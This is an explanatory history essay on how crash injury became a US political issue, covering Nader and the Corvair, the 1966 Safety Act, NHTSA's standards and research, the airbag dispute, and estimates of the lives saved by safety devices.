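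The majority's pontoon comparison was weak. Crashes are common but few cars end up in deep water, and a side rail is an ordinary part that other cars already had, whereas making a car float would change it completely. The majority's better point was that legislatures are more suited than juries to setting a standard for every car.

Both rulings came too late to influence carmakers' decisions in the 1950s, but they show how unsettled the law still was. Until then, injured people and their insurers bore most of the cost of a dangerous interior, so a carmaker that improved it would save them money but save little itself. Advertising safety could even add to a company's legal risk. In the 1930s, people sued Ford when windshields it had described as shatter-proof broke. The Seventh Circuit said those cases differed from Evans's because GM had made no promise about side impacts.

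Weak liability helps explain why the whole industry was slow. It cannot explain why Ford did more than GM, since both faced the same law. GM's dominant market share explains that difference better. In the Larsen case, GM argued that safety standards should come from the new Safety Act. The court pointed to a clause in the Act under which meeting a federal standard does not exempt anyone from common-law liability.

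## How did crash injury become a political issue and then a law?

Doctors began the campaign for safer cars. In 1953 the Colorado State Medical Society called for lap belts in all cars, and the American Medical Association did the same in 1954. Doctors also wanted padded dashboards, better door latches, collapsible steering columns and an end to sharp metal edges, according to Quillette. Dr. Shelden, who had described the dangers of car interiors in the association's journal, estimated that removing these dangers would prevent 75 percent of road deaths, or 28,500 a year. His estimate cannot be right, because by Tourin's figures only about 23,700 car occupants were dying each year.

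Shelden made a better argument about how much proof carmakers needed before acting. In a passage that Nader quoted, Shelden wrote that they should remove known hazards at once and correct any mistakes later, without waiting for statistics on every part. He compared delay to a doctor withholding a treatment known to save lives. The comparison works well for a pointed knob, since replacing it with a smooth one carries no plausible risk, but less well for seat belts, which people had some reason to want tested first.

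### Injury as an epidemic

Epidemiologists gave politicians a way to think about crashes without looking for someone to blame. They study the host who gets a disease, the agent that transmits it and the environment where the two meet, then try to change whichever is easiest. For crashes, these were the driver, the car and the highway.

Daniel Patrick Moynihan learned this approach from doctors while working for the governor of New York. He brought it to a wider public in April 1959 with "Epidemic on the Highways", an article in *The Reporter* magazine. Moynihan wrote that urging people to drive carefully was like fighting typhoid by telling each family to boil its own water. The Federal Highway Administration's *The Federal Role in Highway Safety* (2024) summarises the article at length.

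In 1958 Moynihan's state committee asked the National Safety Council, a private organization, to rate the safety features of different cars. The council replied that this would be against its policy. The committee answered that it wanted the policy changed, and the letters stopped. Moynihan concluded that only the federal government was big enough to take on the carmakers.

William Haddon, a physician at New York State's health department, made the theory more precise. Moynihan had called the car the agent of injury. Haddon argued in the early 1960s that the agent was mechanical energy, which the car carries much as a mosquito carries malaria. Researchers could then look for any way to keep that energy from reaching the body, whatever had caused the crash. Haddon also studied drivers. In a study published in 1962, he and a colleague compared drivers killed in New York City with others who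 passed the crash sites at the same time of day, and found that far more of the dead had been drinking.

### Roberts and the government's cars

Kenneth Roberts, an Alabama Democrat, led a House subcommittee on traffic safety from 1956. He gave doctors and crash researchers their first public forum in Congress, and at first he thought the facts would settle the matter. But in 1961 the Commerce Department opposed his bill for a federal standard on brake fluid, and Roberts told its witness that he was tired of introducing bills and holding hearings.

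Roberts's most successful idea was to require safety equipment on the cars that federal agencies bought. They bought cars in large numbers, and Congress could set requirements for those cars without regulating anyone else's. The House passed this bill by large majorities in 1959 and 1962, but the Senate did not pass it either time. Roberts got it passed in 1964 by agreeing to support a bill on medical care for commercial fishermen, which Warren Magnuson, the chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, wanted. The account comes from Nader's book, as summarised in the Federal Highway Administration's *The Changing Federal Role* (2024). Roberts lost his seat that November, when Barry Goldwater's popularity in Alabama led to the defeat of five Democratic congressmen.

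In June 1965 the General Services Administration, which buys the government's vehicles, published 17 standards for cars of the 1967 model year, including rules on padded dashboards, door latches, seat anchorages and steering columns. Carmakers put most of this equipment on all their cars. Howard Pyle of the National Safety Council told the Senate in 1966 that this made a further law on vehicle design unnecessary. Senator Abraham Ribicoff replied that the companies had gone along only because the Senate called them to testify. Quillette dates the companies' change of mind to before the Senate hearings began, which supports Pyle. But a purchasing rule binds only companies that want to sell to the government, and Nader complained that the agency had let company engineers comment on the final draft until it went to the printers.

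### *Unsafe at Any Speed*

Nader had already called for federal standards in his 1958 student article for the *Harvard Law Record*. He argued that courts lacked the authority and resources to deal with dangerous designs, and that Congress should hand the problem to an administrative agency, as it had done for meat, drugs and airlines. He repeated much of his case in *The Nation* in April 1959, a few weeks before Moynihan's article appeared.

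In 1964 Moynihan, by then an assistant secretary of labor, hired Nader as a consultant at $50 a day. Nader wrote a 234-page report on the federal role in highway safety, with 99 pages of notes. Hardly anyone read it. Moynihan later said he had wanted it mainly so he could point to it when arguing for regulation.

Nader had also given information to James Ridgeway, who wrote "The Corvair Tragedy" for *The New Republic*. The publisher Richard Grossman read it and asked Ridgeway for a book, according to the Pop History Dig. Ridgeway told him that Nader was the one with the information. Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* came out on November 30, 1965.

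The book argues that car design causes many injuries that people blame on drivers, that carmakers knew how to build safer cars but preferred to spend money on styling, and that the federal government should therefore set standards. Nader also tried to explain why the public had not demanded such standards. He described a "traffic safety establishment", funded largely by the car and insurance industries, that kept attention on the driver. His best example was the President's Committee for Traffic Safety. Its two senior staff members worked in government offices and gave instructions to civil servants, but private organisations paid their salaries.

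Nader also attacked the establishment's favourite statistic, the death rate per mile driven. Deaths per 100 million miles had fallen from 11.4 in 1940 to 5.2 in 1962, but deaths per 100,000 people had barely moved, from 26.1 in 1940 to 24.9 in 1964. He called the progress an illusion, which goes too far, since driving a mile had become less deadly. But people were driving many more miles, so their chance of dying on the road in a given year was about the same. The rate per person is a better guide to how much the problem still mattered, though the per-mile rate is the better test of whether cars, roads and drivers had improved.

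The National Safety Council answered that only 13 of its 201 directors worked for carmakers, and that the car industry and related businesses supplied a little over 14 percent of the $2.96 million it spent on traffic safety in 1965. That share was about $415,000, roughly the entire annual budget of Cornell's car crash project in the mid-1950s. The council also pointed to many articles and speeches, going back to 1924, in which it had expressed concern about vehicles. Its complaint that Nader had neglected whether people would wear seat belts was stronger.

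### The Corvair

In his first chapter, Nader claimed that the Chevrolet Corvair, GM's rear-engined compact, was prone to going out of control and rolling over. This is the best-known and most disputed part of the book.

The dispute is about how the Corvair handled in a hard turn. Most American cars of the time understeered, meaning that they drifted towards the outside of the bend as the sideways force grew, and the driver turned the wheel further to compensate. An oversteering car tightens its turn instead, so the driver has to ease the wheel back. Critics said the 1960 to 1963 Corvairs changed from understeer to oversteer mid-turn, and that drivers used to other cars would react wrongly.

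Nader wrote to the Secretary of Transportation about the Chevrolet Corvair in September 1970. Federal engineers then reviewed GM's documents and, in 1971, tested Corvairs in Texas alongside a Ford Falcon, a Plymouth Valiant, a Volkswagen and a Renault. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Evaluation of the 1960-1963 Corvair Handling and Stability* (1972) confirmed that the car changed to oversteer at between 0.4 and 0.5 g of sideways acceleration, and found that it reached its limit of control at 0.6 g. But GM research had found that drivers surprised by an obstacle do not try to swerve harder than about 0.3 g, and in a separate study the highest of 10,290 measurements on ordinary curves was 0.26 g. The agency concluded that the Corvair was not abnormally likely to lose control or roll over.

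Sideways acceleration is v²/r, where v is the car's speed and r is the radius of the turn. Lawyers suing GM alleged that drivers could lose control at speeds as low as 22 mph (9.8 m/s). To reach 0.4 g at that speed, a driver would have to turn on a radius of 9.8²/(0.4 × 9.81), or about 25 m. This could happen if someone took a street corner too fast, but not in normal driving.

The tests had serious limits, several of which the agency admitted. Its engineers had never validated their procedures or checked them against real driving. They used only dry pavement and never drove a car from gravel onto a paved road. They tried incorrect tyre pressures in only one manoeuvre, although the early Corvair needed unusually low pressure in its front tyres to handle as GM intended. The agency also refused a request from one of Nader's associates to let independent observers attend, though it later had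 three outside engineers review the work. It concluded in part that the Corvair did at least as well as "some" cars of its day, but this was a weak standard because two of the comparison cars were small rear-engined imports.

Nader has never conceded the point, according to Quillette. Crash records would be better evidence than test manoeuvres, because crashes often involve the rare driver who swerves at more than 0.3 g. The available records were limited, but they showed the Corvair rolling over about as often as other light American cars. It was therefore probably not the uniquely dangerous car Nader described, though it may have been more dangerous than its rivals if the owner neglected the tyres.

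The agency's verdict on the Corvair's handling has little bearing on crashworthiness, because handling is about avoiding the first collision. The Texas tests did not address Nader's case for safer interiors, which came from Cornell and other crash researchers. Nor was the agency testing for crashworthiness problems such as the steering shaft that injured Erling Larsen in his 1963 Corvair.

### Ribicoff's hearings

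Ribicoff had promoted traffic safety as governor of Connecticut, yet he later said he first heard of the car as a factor in accidents from a newspaper article in December 1964. He asked an aide, Jerome Sonosky, to arrange hearings. Sonosky met Nader, talked with him for three hours and told Ribicoff there was no need to look for other experts. Nader became an unpaid adviser to Ribicoff's subcommittee.

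The Levin Center counts 11 hearings between March 1965 and March 1966, with 46 witnesses. The opening days disappointed Ribicoff. Most of the other senators and the press stayed away, and officials from two federal departments said they saw no need for a larger federal role, though Moynihan disagreed. The room filled in July, when GM's chairman and president testified and Robert Kennedy questioned them about the company's spending on safety research. Nader sat behind a door during that session, passing notes to an aide.

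When Nader himself testified on February 10, 1966, his book was controversial and its sales were modest. He told the senators that the crashworthy car should be the first priority, calling it a "second line of defense" for careless or drunk drivers and for anyone they hit.

### The detectives

GM faced more than 100 lawsuits over the Corvair when Nader's book appeared, and its lawyers wanted to know whether he was working with the plaintiffs. Kennedy later agreed that GM had a right to investigate charges against its product. But Vincent Gillen, who led the detectives GM hired, told his agents to look into Nader's politics, friends, drinking and sex life. They questioned almost 60 of his friends and relatives, pretending that an employer was considering him for a job.

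The *Washington Post* reported on February 13 that someone had been following Nader, and on March 9 GM admitted to what it called a routine investigation. Nader also said he had received anonymous late-night calls and that two women had tried to lure him into compromising situations. GM's president, James Roche, denied that the company's investigators were responsible for either, and the hearing did not establish that they were.

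Ribicoff called Roche before the subcommittee on March 22, in front of television cameras. Roche apologised to Nader and to the senators. Time's *The Spies Who Were Caught Cold* reported that he apologised again at the end of the six-hour session and promised that GM would not investigate its critics in future. Nader appeared on all three networks' news programmes that evening, and his book became a bestseller. He sued GM for invasion of privacy, and in 1970 the company paid him $425,000 without admitting guilt.

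Ribicoff told Nader that the detectives had found nothing wrong with him. But Quillette reports that they learned he had drawn a good salary from the Labor Department, had bought Ford stock before GM's executives testified, had shared research with the lawyers suing GM, and was helping to direct the hearings at which he appeared as an independent witness. Those facts are relevant to how neutral a witness he was, but not to whether a rigid steering column can crush a driver's chest, and GM could hardly use them once the public knew how it had collected them.

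### A weak bill becomes a strong one

President Johnson asked Congress for a traffic safety law in his State of the Union address in January 1966 and sent a bill on March 2. The bill allowed but did not require the Secretary of Commerce to set safety standards for cars. Ribicoff objected, and the Senate Commerce Committee rewrote the bill to require interim standards by January 31, 1967, and revised ones a year later. The House extended the standards to trucks and buses and called for used-car standards. The final Act banned the sale of new vehicles that failed the standards, let federal inspectors into factories and required manufacturers to tell owners about safety defects.

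Carmakers had little presence in Washington and fought these changes badly. They proposed that the government work through the Vehicle Equipment Safety Commission, a body set up by the states. The Justice Department objected that this would let the industry largely control when new safety devices appeared. George Romney, who had left American Motors and become governor of Michigan, wanted the states to have the final say on enforcement. Johnson answered that the alternative to federal standards was 50 different sets of state standards. Carmakers also had reason to dislike that prospect, because they sold the same cars in every state.

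Nobody in either chamber voted against the bill. Accounts give the House tally as either 371–0 or 365–0 because the House voted twice. The Association of Centers for the Study of Congress records the earlier House vote. Voteview records the later one in *89th Congress > House > Vote 320* and the Senate vote in *89th Congress > Senate > Vote 335*.

| Date in 1966 | What the chamber voted on | Tally |
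|---|---|---|
| June 24 | Senate passes its bill | 76–0 |
| August 17 | House passes its own version | 371–0 |
| August 31 | House accepts the compromise between the two | 365–0 |

Johnson signed the Safety Act on September 9, together with a separate act on state highway safety programmes.

### Why did it pass?

The most popular explanation is Nader. The *Washington Post* called him a "one-man lobby for the public" in August 1966, and *How Ralph Nader Changed Car Safety in America* (Daugherty, 2026) still tells the story as David against Goliath. In the same article, Nader's biographer Justin Martin claims more modestly that features such as padded dashboards might have become standard anyway and that Nader sped them up.

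Nader clearly mattered, because he knew the evidence better than anyone on the subcommittee's staff and kept lobbying for the bill after the hearings ended. But he also relied on others. His facts came from Cornell and the doctors, an assistant secretary of labor paid him to study those facts, and a senator gave him a public platform.

Historians have given this network more weight. Wetmore's *Redefining Risks and Redistributing Responsibilities* (2004) treats the 1960s debate over crashworthiness as an effort by safety advocates to shift responsibility from drivers to technology that could compensate for drivers' mistakes. Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst's *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990) traces the thinking behind the Act to the epidemiologists' view of injury. Joel Eastman's *Styling vs. Safety* devotes a chapter to the origins of crash protection. The network was also visible in Congress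 before Nader was. The U.S. House of Representatives' printed witness list for a hearing in 1963 or 1964 includes Moynihan, rocket-sled researcher John Stapp, and the head of accident prevention at the Public Health Service.

This explanation is incomplete, because the network had existed for ten years without getting a law. Moynihan noticed in 1959 that no organisation would lobby for Roberts's bill. Berkeley Media Studies Group's *Auto hazard control* likewise judges that the advocates of safer design had no real influence on carmakers in the late 1950s and got little public attention. The advocates' work explains the law's form, but something else has to explain why it passed in 1966.

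Kenneth Whyte, who wrote the Quillette article, thinks Congress wanted to punish GM and take the credit. He draws on two journalists who covered the bill. Elizabeth Drew wrote in the *Atlantic Monthly* that politicians had discovered that car safety was "good politics" and were competing to lead on it. Dan Cordtz of *Fortune* found that congressmen had little interest in the theory of the second collision. Many of the bill's strong supporters told him that GM's conduct had done the most to create the climate for a tough law.

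This is good evidence because it comes from people who were there, but it supports a narrower claim than Whyte's. Cordtz's sources were explaining why the bill was tough. Johnson had announced his plan for a law in January, the *Washington Post* had endorsed federal design standards on February 1, and the administration's bill reached Congress a week before GM admitted to the investigation. The House had also twice passed Roberts's purchasing bill, years before anyone in Congress had a grudge against GM. Without the detectives, Congress would probably still have passed a law in 1966 or soon after, but with weaker powers and looser deadlines. We also can't judge the law by the motives of congressmen, since a legislator who wanted to hurt GM and knew nothing about injury could still vote for a sensible standard that others had worked out.

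Whyte and Nader's admirers also give too little weight to the death toll. Road deaths rose 29 percent between 1961 and 1965, from about 38,000 to about 49,000. More driving explains part of the increase, but deaths per mile were also rising, after decades in which they had mostly fallen. Defenders of the three Es had always been able to cite that falling rate as their best argument. By 1965 they no longer could, and Moynihan, Nader and the doctors now had an alternative ready.

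Johnson also chose a member of the network to lead the new agency. At the signing ceremony, he announced that he would nominate Haddon, who had by then written more than 40 publications on accidents and safety, according to the LBJ Library (1966).

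## Did the 1966 law create the research field?

The study of crash injury already existed before the Safety Act, which enlarged it and changed its direction. By the time Haddon took office, Cornell had been collecting injury records for more than a decade, Wayne State had published its tolerance curve, and researchers had been meeting at the Stapp conferences on car crashes since 1955. The Act's share in the later growth is less clear, because carmakers began paying for more research while Congress was still debating a law.

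### What the Act required

The *National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966* required the federal government to set minimum performance standards for new vehicles. Each standard had to be practicable, objective and relevant to safety. A performance standard sets a result and leaves the design to the manufacturer. For example, the government could limit the force on a driver's chest in a test, but it could not tell GM how to build a steering column.

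Each manufacturer certified that its own vehicles met the standards and attached a permanent label to each one. The government did not approve cars before they went on sale. In 1967, the U.S. Department of Transportation announced that companies could design the label themselves. *Motor Vehicle Safety* (Canis, 2021) describes much the same system more than fifty years later. NHTSA buys a sample of cars from dealers after a model goes on sale, tests them, and can order a recall if they fail.

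A manufacturer that broke the rules faced a penalty of up to $1,000 per vehicle, but no more than $400,000 for a related series of violations. GM made about $400,000 in profit every two hours in 1964. Courts could also stop the sale of cars that failed a standard, which was a much more serious threat.

Manufacturers had to notify owners of safety defects by certified mail and send the government a copy of the notice. If the government found a defect itself, it could order the manufacturer to notify owners. The Act did not require manufacturers to repair cars they had already sold to the public, although publicity usually led them to do so.

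The Act required the government to do research. The responsible official had to collect data on how a vehicle's performance affected injuries, and could buy cars for testing and give grants to states and nonprofit institutions. If federal money paid for more than a minimal part of a project, the results had to be freely available to the public. Before the Act, carmakers had published some of their work and shared some designs without being required to.

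Two new federal safety bureaus merged in June 1967 to form the National Highway Safety Bureau, according to the Eno Center for Transportation. Congress turned it into NHTSA at the end of 1970.

### Where the first standards came from

Congress gave the agency less than five months to issue the first standards and told it to base them on existing ones. A seat belt standard took effect in March 1967, 20 more on January 1, 1968, and another that April.

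*An Analysis of Industry Responses to Federal Regulations in Safety Requirements* (Bunch and Kubacki, 1978) traced the origin of each of these 22 standards. Sixteen came wholly or partly from the government's rules for the cars it bought. Two came from the Society of Automotive Engineers, one from the American Standards Association, one from an earlier federal regulation on seat belts and one from what carmakers were already doing. Only the standard for wheel nuts and wheel discs had no such source, and the industry thought it frivolous.

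Bunch and Kubacki got the industry's opinions from Arch Doty, who had followed the standards for the manufacturers' association until 1977. Doty rated nearly all of the first 22 standards as good or acceptable. Approval from someone in the industry is fairly good evidence that the standards demanded little that carmakers were unwilling to do, but it does little to show that they saved lives.

Before the federal steering-column standard, manufacturers had spent more than eight years developing columns that absorbed energy, and GM was already fitting them to all its cars. In the standard's test, a body form hit the steering wheel at 15 mph, and the force on its chest could not exceed 2,500 pounds (11.1 kN).

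This limit on force implies a minimum stopping distance. If the part of the body that hits the wheel has a mass of 35 kg, a force of 11.1 kN decelerates it at about 32 g. Stopping from 15 mph at that rate takes 7 cm. In 1970 the agency proposed raising the speed to 20 mph and cutting the force to 1,200 pounds, which by the same calculation would have required 26 cm. The agency dropped the proposal after manufacturers argued that it was unreasonably severe. The proposal would have required a much better column than the existing technology that the original rule had made compulsory.

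The first standards therefore drew little or nothing from research under the Act. They relied on earlier work and expert judgement, and the Transportation Research Board reports that the agency began investing in vehicle research only after issuing them. Brenner (1969), the safety bureau's acting director, told Congress that the early standards mostly covered fairly simple features. He said the bureau was working on 25 new standards, but many important rules would have to wait until research solved problems that nobody yet understood.

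### Who paid, before and after

Before 1964, research outside the car companies depended on a few small programmes such as ACIR. The research was varied, though, and continued as the political campaign grew. An item from July 1964, reprinted in Science News' *1960s research paid off in automotive safety*, describes investigators who were studying windshield injuries and planned to make lifelike scalps, faces, necks and eyes for dummies.

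In 1965, Ford, GM and the manufacturers' association gave the University of Michigan $10 million for a Highway Safety Research Institute. This was about 25 times ACIR's annual budget in the mid-1950s, and nearly as much as the $11 million Congress would authorise for the first year of the whole federal vehicle programme. According to ATLAS Center's *UMTRI*, $4 million of the gift paid for the institute's building, which opened in 1969.

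The threat of regulation was probably a major reason for the gift. Michigan Engineering's *Roadway safety research and automated vehicle testing join forces at U-Michigan* (2025) says the gift came when the federal government was considering what to do about rising deaths. It also came in the same year as Ribicoff's first hearings. But a law was not yet certain, and the companies had also begun to worry about the deaths themselves.

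SNAC's *University of Michigan. Transportation Research Institute* says the manufacturers were then lobbying strongly for a federal programme. This is surprising because in 1966 they tried to have a body set up by the states take the lead on standards. They may have wanted federal research, or federal work on roads and drivers, but not federal rules for cars.

After 1966 the federal government became a regular sponsor of crash-safety research. Congress authorised up to $11 million, $17 million and $23 million for the vehicle programme in its first three fiscal years, for regulation as well as research. OpenTheBooks' *DOT National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* lists actual spending of $3 million in 1967, $40 million in 1969 and $130 million in 1972, but for all of the agency's work. Federal spending on all kinds of highway safety research averaged about $55 million a year, adjusted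 for inflation, from 1975 to 1981 and then fell by more than a third.

Little of this money went to crashworthiness. The table compares some of the known sums, converted to 1990 prices with the consumer price index.

| Money for research | Amount at the time | In 1990 prices |
|---|---|---|
| ACIR, per year in the mid-1950s | $0.4 million | $2 million |
| Carmakers' studies towards a safe car in 1965, by Kennedy's figure | $8 million | $33 million |
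| Carmakers' gift to Michigan in 1965, paid once | $10 million | $41 million |
| NHTSA's crashworthiness and injury research, per year around 1990 | $8 million | $8 million |
| NHTSA's request for crashworthiness research in 2018 | $16.1 million | $8 million |

The categories do not match exactly, and Kennedy was attacking the industry when he gave his figure. Even so, the 1990 public programme was only about four times the size of ACIR alone, and probably smaller than the industry's own effort. The Transportation Research Board thought the three biggest carmakers together were spending more than NHTSA on crashworthiness and injury biomechanics, though the carmakers published little about their budgets. The Board also noted that NHTSA's early injury research built on work that GM had done or paid for.

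The federal programme did pay for some work that companies had less reason to attempt. In 1968 it began developing experimental safety vehicles. A later stage, the Research Safety Vehicle programme, lasted seven years and cost $30 million. Manufacturers built prototypes with airbags, antilock brakes and seat belts that tightened in an emergency, and carmakers put some of these features into ordinary cars without being required to. Liberty Mutual had paid for a safety car in the 1950s, but the federal effort was much larger. It ended in the early 1980s, and one of the prototypes, a very small car, still did not steer and handle well enough for production.

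### Better data and public ratings

The clearest gain was in national data. From 1975 the federal government recorded every fatal crash on public roads in what is now the Fatality Analysis Reporting System. Unlike ACIR's mostly rural sample, it covered the whole country. It left out crashes in which a seat belt saved everyone, so researchers needed other ways to estimate how many people a safety feature had saved.

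NHTSA also began formally evaluating its standards in 1975, including those for steering columns, windshields and head restraints. This gave researchers a new kind of work, since no federal standards existed before 1967.

In 1978 NHTSA started the New Car Assessment Program, which crashes cars and publishes the results for buyers. Its frontal test ran at 35 mph, compared with 30 mph in the safety standard, so the car had to absorb 36 percent more energy. The Transportation Research Board reported that the dummies' average injury scores fell each year. The published results also gave buyers some of the information Nader had said they lacked.

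The insurance industry had its own reasons to pay for research. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) was founded in 1959, seven years before the Act, according to its *Who we are*. By about 1990 it had a budget of $8 million a year and was analysing injuries in real crashes. It began publishing its own crashworthiness ratings in 1995. *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's crashworthiness ratings program* (Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan, 2026) reports that insurers have contributed $600 million in total to the institute and its sister organisation. The law did not fund the institute's work but did influence it, because the institute set out to push carmakers beyond the federal standards.

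### How a rule produced research

Regulation created a demand for measurements that earlier researchers had managed without. An engineer can compare two dashboards using a rough dummy, as long as it is the same dummy both times, but a government that can ban the sale of a car needs a test that gives the same result in any laboratory.

This became a legal problem when NHTSA tried to require "passive" protection, meaning devices that work without any action by the occupant, which in practice meant airbags. It did so mainly because only 20 to 30 percent of people wore lap belts, and 1 to 5 percent wore a lap and shoulder belt together. The agency first raised the idea in July 1969, with a target date of January 1972. After many revisions, its rule required full passive protection in all new cars from August 1975.

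Chrysler, Ford, American Motors, Jeep and a group of importers challenged the rule, arguing that the government could require only technology that already existed. In *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972), the Sixth Circuit rejected this argument because it would have limited every standard to the industry's own pace of invention. The court quoted a Senate report that gave "greater auto safety and safety-related research" by the industry as a principal aim of the law. The ruling meant that NHTSA could require companies to develop new technology.

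But the companies prevailed in the dispute over the crash-test dummy. The rule used a Society of Automotive Engineers specification that allowed the neck to be anything from very stiff to very flexible, which affected the forces on the head. It also allowed large differences in how the chest and head responded. The society's own subcommittee had said the document could serve only as a guide.

A difference between two permitted dummies could decide whether a car passed. The Head Injury Criterion raises acceleration to the power of 2.5, so if the dummies differed by 20 percent in head acceleration, over pulses of the same shape and length, their scores would differ by a factor of 1.2^2.5, or roughly 1.58. A car that scored 800 with one dummy would score about 1,260 with the other, so it could pass a limit of 1,000 in the manufacturer's laboratory and fail in the government's.

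NHTSA promised not to penalise a company if the dummies caused the difference between two test results. The court replied that this would leave officials to judge the cause, whereas the Act required objective measurement. It held that the government could require companies to invent a safety device, but not to invent the instrument for testing it at the same time. NHTSA therefore could not require passive protection until a reasonable time after it had specified a proper dummy.

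Judge William Miller dissented on this point. He thought "objective" simply meant measurable, and that the Act separated a standard from the method of checking compliance. He also warned that the ruling would postpone a promising device indefinitely. Miller was right to worry about delay, but the majority had the better argument about fairness, because a company can't design a car to meet a limit if the result depends on which dummy the government buys.

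The ruling gave NHTSA a strong reason to pay for better dummies, and its 1973 agreement with GM was a step towards the Hybrid III dummy. The ruling also affected other parts of the same standard. Ford soon returned to the Sixth Circuit to dispute what the ruling meant for a later amendment allowing seat belts that kept a car from starting until the people in front had fastened them.

The new side-impact standard followed a similar course. NHTSA worked on it for about ten years before proposing it in 1988. Its researchers ran cadaver tests at different speeds, related the accelerations to the injuries, and designed a new dummy from the results. Industry researchers objected that the dummy predicted damage to soft organs poorly, and GM proposed different criteria. The rule could cost carmakers more than $1 billion a year, but the Transportation Research Board found that federal funding for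 injury research was too small to settle the argument.

### The airbag fight

The dispute over airbags continued after the dummy improved. Drivers hated the systems that kept a car from starting until seat belts were fastened, and in 1974 Congress banned the government from requiring them. A new administration issued another passive-restraint rule in 1977, and the next one cancelled it in 1981. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that NHTSA had not properly justified the cancellation. The agency issued a new rule in 1984, but offered to drop it if states with two-thirds of the population passed adequate seat belt laws.

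Congress required airbags in a 1991 law, and they became compulsory in all new cars from September 1997, more than 25 years after NHTSA's first target date. GM had announced in 1970 that passive protection would be standard on all its cars by the fall of 1974.

The carmakers had a reasonable case that belts protected people better than airbags. The court record included a Swedish study of more than 28,000 crashes in which nobody wearing a lap and shoulder belt died at speeds below 60 mph. But getting people to wear belts was difficult, and projections in the record showed that laws or devices would not raise use above 60 percent. When Michigan passed a belt law in 1985, UMTRI, as the Michigan institute is now called, found that use rose from less than 20 percent to more than 60 percent. A belt law was a serious alternative to airbags, though it still left many people unprotected.

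The dispute produced research on airbags, crash-test dummies and why people did not wear seat belts. But by the late 1970s, disagreement over cost, belt use and how much the government should require had become a bigger cause of the delay than a shortage of research.

### From standards to recalls

Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst argue in *The Struggle for Auto Safety* that NHTSA largely turned from writing standards to ordering recalls. Courts demanded detailed justification for a new rule but were much more willing to uphold a recall, since most people accept that a company should fix a defective product.

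The pace of rulemaking fits their account. Bunch and Kubacki counted 22 standards in the first 18 months and 20 in the following nine years, a fall from about 15 a year to about two. They also noted that after the 1973 energy crisis, carmakers could argue that safety equipment made cars heavier and less fuel-efficient.

But some slowing was inevitable, because the agency could copy most of the early standards, while many of the later ones needed new research. Recalls were also large from the start. Brenner reported that by March 1969, three years before the Chrysler ruling, manufacturers had announced defect campaigns covering 11.2 million vehicles, more than a year's American production. The bureau's own actions had directly prompted less than a quarter of these. Testing against the standards was much weaker. Brenner called it "little more than a token effort", and the bureau had no test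 facility of its own.

The change mattered for research because a recall requires narrower evidence than a crash standard. To show that a wheel may break, investigators need complaints, broken wheels and some engineering tests, but they don't need to know how much force a rib can bear. An agency that relies on recalls therefore has less reason to pay for injury biomechanics than one that is writing a new crash standard.

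### Research for the regulator

NHTSA's crash research concentrated on dummies, injury limits and tests, and left most product design to the industry. This was the main way the Act redirected the field. Cornell researchers had studied which parts of a car hurt people. As a regulator, NHTSA also had to decide which dummy readings should make a car illegal.

Tying research so closely to rules had a drawback. Bunch and Kubacki cite interviews from the 1970s in which people complained to consultants that NHTSA favoured demonstrations and quick results over basic study. The Transportation Research Board made a similar criticism in 1990. After the cuts of the 1980s, long-term work on injury biomechanics and driver behaviour suffered most, and many trained scientists left the field. Public research spending per year of working life lost was about 17 times as high for cancer as for road crashes.

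The Act probably did more to sustain the field than to start it. Carmakers and insurers would have continued some research without it, but they had no duty to publish their results, and no company could have built a national record of fatal crashes on its own. GM was already developing steering columns and using crash sleds before 1966, which is the strongest reason to doubt this view. But GM did much of that work under pressure from doctors, Congress and lawyers to do more, so it does not show what the company would have done without that pressure.

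NHTSA still does this kind of research, but its total budget doesn't show how much. OpenTheBooks gives estimated spending of $1.7 billion for 2026, which includes road safety programmes unrelated to crash laboratories. A more detailed budget from the U.S. Department of Transportation (2020) lists a request of $44.7 million for all of NHTSA's research in 2018, including $16.1 million for crashworthiness. The crashworthiness request was about the same in real terms as the crashworthiness budget of 1990.

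In 2025 the department still presented a new dummy, THOR-05F. OpenOMB's *Vehicle Safety and Behavioral Research Programs* shows that one research account, with funds available through 2026, had $17.7 million left over from earlier years. Multi-year accounts normally have unspent money, so this does not mean NHTSA had more than it needed. A research programme also needs engineers and laboratories to spend the money on.

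## How many lives did safer car design save?

In a study for NHTSA, *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, Kahane (2015) estimated that safety devices in American cars and light trucks (including pickups, vans and SUVs) saved 613,501 lives from 1960 to 2012. NHTSA has since extended the count to 2019 and now puts the total at more than 860,000.

| Device | Lives saved, 1960–2012 |
|---|---|
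| Seat belts | 329,715 |
| Energy-absorbing steering columns | 79,989 |
| Frontal airbags | 42,856 |
| Stronger door locks | 42,135 |
| Safer dashboards and padding for the head | 34,477 |
| Side-impact protection | 32,288 |
| Other crash protection, including child seats | 24,861 |
| Crash avoidance, such as better brakes | 27,179 |

Crashworthiness therefore accounts for about 586,000 of the lives saved, or 96 percent. The Regulatory Review's *Safety Standards Make an Impact* gives 561,460, but that figure includes only the six largest groups of devices.

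In the 1950s, Nader estimated that safer design and restraints would save 20,000 to 30,000 lives a year. Kahane's yearly count of lives saved passed 20,000 in 1999 and peaked at 30,312 in 2007. Nader was roughly right about what was possible, though reaching that range took forty years, much more driving and some devices that did not exist when he wrote.

### Counting people who did not die

The federal record covers only fatal crashes, so Kahane estimated the number of lives saved from the number of deaths. A lap and shoulder belt cuts a car occupant's risk of death by about 45 percent. If 100 people died wearing belts, then about 100/(1 − 0.45), or 182, must have been in crashes that would have killed them without belts. The belts saved the other 82. Kahane calls this "a leap of faith", since no one can identify the 82.

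For a car with several devices, Kahane removed them from the calculation one at a time, starting with the newest. Suppose 381 belted drivers died in head-on crashes in cars with airbags. Airbags reduce the risk of death in such crashes by 25.3 percent, so without them 381/0.747, or 510, would have died. Belts reduce the risk by 42 percent, so without belts the number rises to 879. With a rigid steering column as well, it rises to 1,000, so the three devices together saved 619 people.

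The order of removal does not affect this total, but it changes how much credit each device gets:

| Device | Lives credited, newest removed first | Lives credited, steering column removed first |
|---|---|---|
| Airbag | 129 | 147 |
| Belt | 369 | 420 |
| Steering column | 121 | 52 |
| Total | 619 | 619 |

The figures for single devices are therefore less certain than the total. For the same reason, NHTSA has two figures for the lives that seat belts saved in 2012. Kahane's is 15,485. The official one is 12,174, which is how many more people would have died in the same cars if nobody had worn a belt.

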